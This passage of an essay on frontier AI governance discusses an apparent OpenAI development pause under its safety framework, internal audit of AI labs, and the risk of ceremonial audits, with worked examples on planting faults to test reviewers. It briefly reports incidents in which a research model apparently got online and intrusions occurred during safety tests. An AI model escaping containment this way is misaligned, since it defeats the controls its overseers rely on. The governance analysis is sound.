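A rule plausibly caused the August pause. Fortune writes that the framework "had committed OpenAI to pausing model development" once a model reached the Critical threshold. Strictly, the framework requires OpenAI to stop work only if it does not have adequate safeguards ready. But the company had adopted that requirement in April 2025, sixteen months before the pause, and it acted on preliminary evidence rather than waiting for a firm result.

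The timing was also bad for business. 刘 cites reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by 18 per cent in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some investors were disappointed because Anthropic was earning far more. A company that didn't take its framework seriously would have had good reason to ignore it that month.

Other evidence suggests that OpenAI had not prepared for the rule to apply. It told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In its reply to the 2026 survey, it described the framework's implementation as still "in progress". In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. If suitable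 safeguards for a Critical model had existed by then, OpenAI would not have needed to stop. The pause therefore shows that its leaders took the threshold seriously but had been slow to prepare for it.

The rule does not fully explain what happened in August either. The pause seems to have covered more than Astra, most likely because of the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but agreed that the incident had added urgency. The simplest explanation is that the framework required OpenAI to do something about Astra, and the company did more because of the break-in.

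The decision to pause in September seems to have come before the rule. The framework's thresholds concern what a model can do, and do not require all frontier training to stop if one research model gets online. OpenAI stopped anyway, then wrote stricter rules on containment. Learning this way is reasonable, and airlines and nuclear plants got many of their safety rules after accidents. But a rule written just after a frightening event has the whole company's attention. A better test will come in a year or two, when people think less about the event and a halt would delay an important release.

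Outsiders also have trouble telling what a pause means. 刘 quotes sceptics who suggested that labs could use "paused for safety" to explain away a training run that had gone badly, and who asked what evidence the public would see that the safeguards were complete. Axios reported that Anthropic saw no need for a pause because its safeguards prevented the misbehaviour that might require one. According to The Next Web, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report. Yet it had disclosed three intrusions of its own in July, also during safety tests. Someone without access to both companies could not tell whether Anthropic was too relaxed or the company that paused was too cautious.

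A pause would be more informative if the company announced the conditions for resuming work at the start, and if someone other than the people who wanted to resume checked that those conditions had been met.

### Internal audit

Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check whether an organisation's controls work and report to its board. Banks, listed companies and public bodies have used them for decades. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI labs could use them too. It finds little evidence that anyone currently checks whether labs as a whole comply with their own safety frameworks, because outside testers mostly examine particular models.

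At OpenAI, an auditor would ask whether the Safety Advisory Group received honest test results, whether the company's leaders read its advice in time, and whether staff then put the promised safeguards in place.

Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels of audit. The table's last column applies them to the invented company that requires a person to approve code written by AI.

| Level | What auditors examine | How soon findings go out of date | Disruption to releases | A question for the invented company |
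|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, and whether tests and filters work | Quickly | High | How often do the agents write faulty code? |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring, response to incidents | Less quickly | Medium | Can an agent install a change without approval? |
| Governance | Who decides, who can override, how warnings reach the top | Slowly | Low | Who grants exemptions, and does the board know? |

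The system level is probably the best place to start auditing delegation rules, because an auditor can find out there whether people and software follow them. The findings should also remain useful when the next model arrives. Model audits need scarce experts and can delay a release. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major new model appears about every 110 days, so a yearly audit of models would miss most of them. They suggest checking different things at different intervals and auditing some controls continuously.

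The company must also decide who will carry out the audits. Its own staff know the systems and pose less of a security risk, but they may hesitate to criticise colleagues. An outside firm is more independent but needs access to some of the company's most valuable secrets. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two, with a chief audit executive inside the company bringing in outside specialists. To protect sensitive material, the company could keep it in a secure room or give auditors access for a limited time.

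None of this makes an auditor fully independent, because the company still pays the auditor. Reporting to the board helps only if the board is willing and able to act on bad news, which may be difficult in a company dominated by its founders. An auditor also usually cannot stop a release. The EU's Code of Practice gives the idea some support. It requires signatories to assign responsibility for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate, but lets them choose how.

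### The danger of auditing paperwork

Sceptics object that audits can make organisations better at producing evidence of control without making them safer. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors rarely have the time or expertise to judge the work, so they check whether the organisation has a system for controlling it. Staff then learn to produce the forms, minutes and signatures that auditors look for, and the audit becomes ceremonial in Meyer and Rowan's sense.

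The American bank Wells Fargo had a large internal audit department while its employees were opening millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. At the invented software company, an auditor who only counted approvals would find no problem. Worse, the company might respond by making reviewers fill in a longer form, which would use up some of the two minutes they have for each change.

Audits can avoid this if auditors test what the control achieves. At a software company, for example, an auditor could plant faulty changes, see which ones reviewers catch, and remove the rest before customers use them. If reviewers miss one fault in twenty, an auditor who plants 20 has a 36 per cent chance of seeing them catch every one, and could wrongly conclude that review is perfect. The auditor would need to plant 59 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one miss. Auditors should also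 include good changes, because reviewers who reject everything would catch every fault.

Armed forces should not plant false targets in a real war, because one that got through could kill people, but they can do so in exercises. They can also recheck real decisions afterwards. An auditor could take a random sample of approved targets and give fresh analysts the raw images and reports, with no time limit and without the AI's recommendation. This would also help to answer Davidovic's concern, since the analysts would choose for themselves what to look at. If they judged one approval in twenty to be a mistake, and the sample was typical, a force striking 340 targets a day would be hitting about 17 a day that a careful reviewer would have refused.
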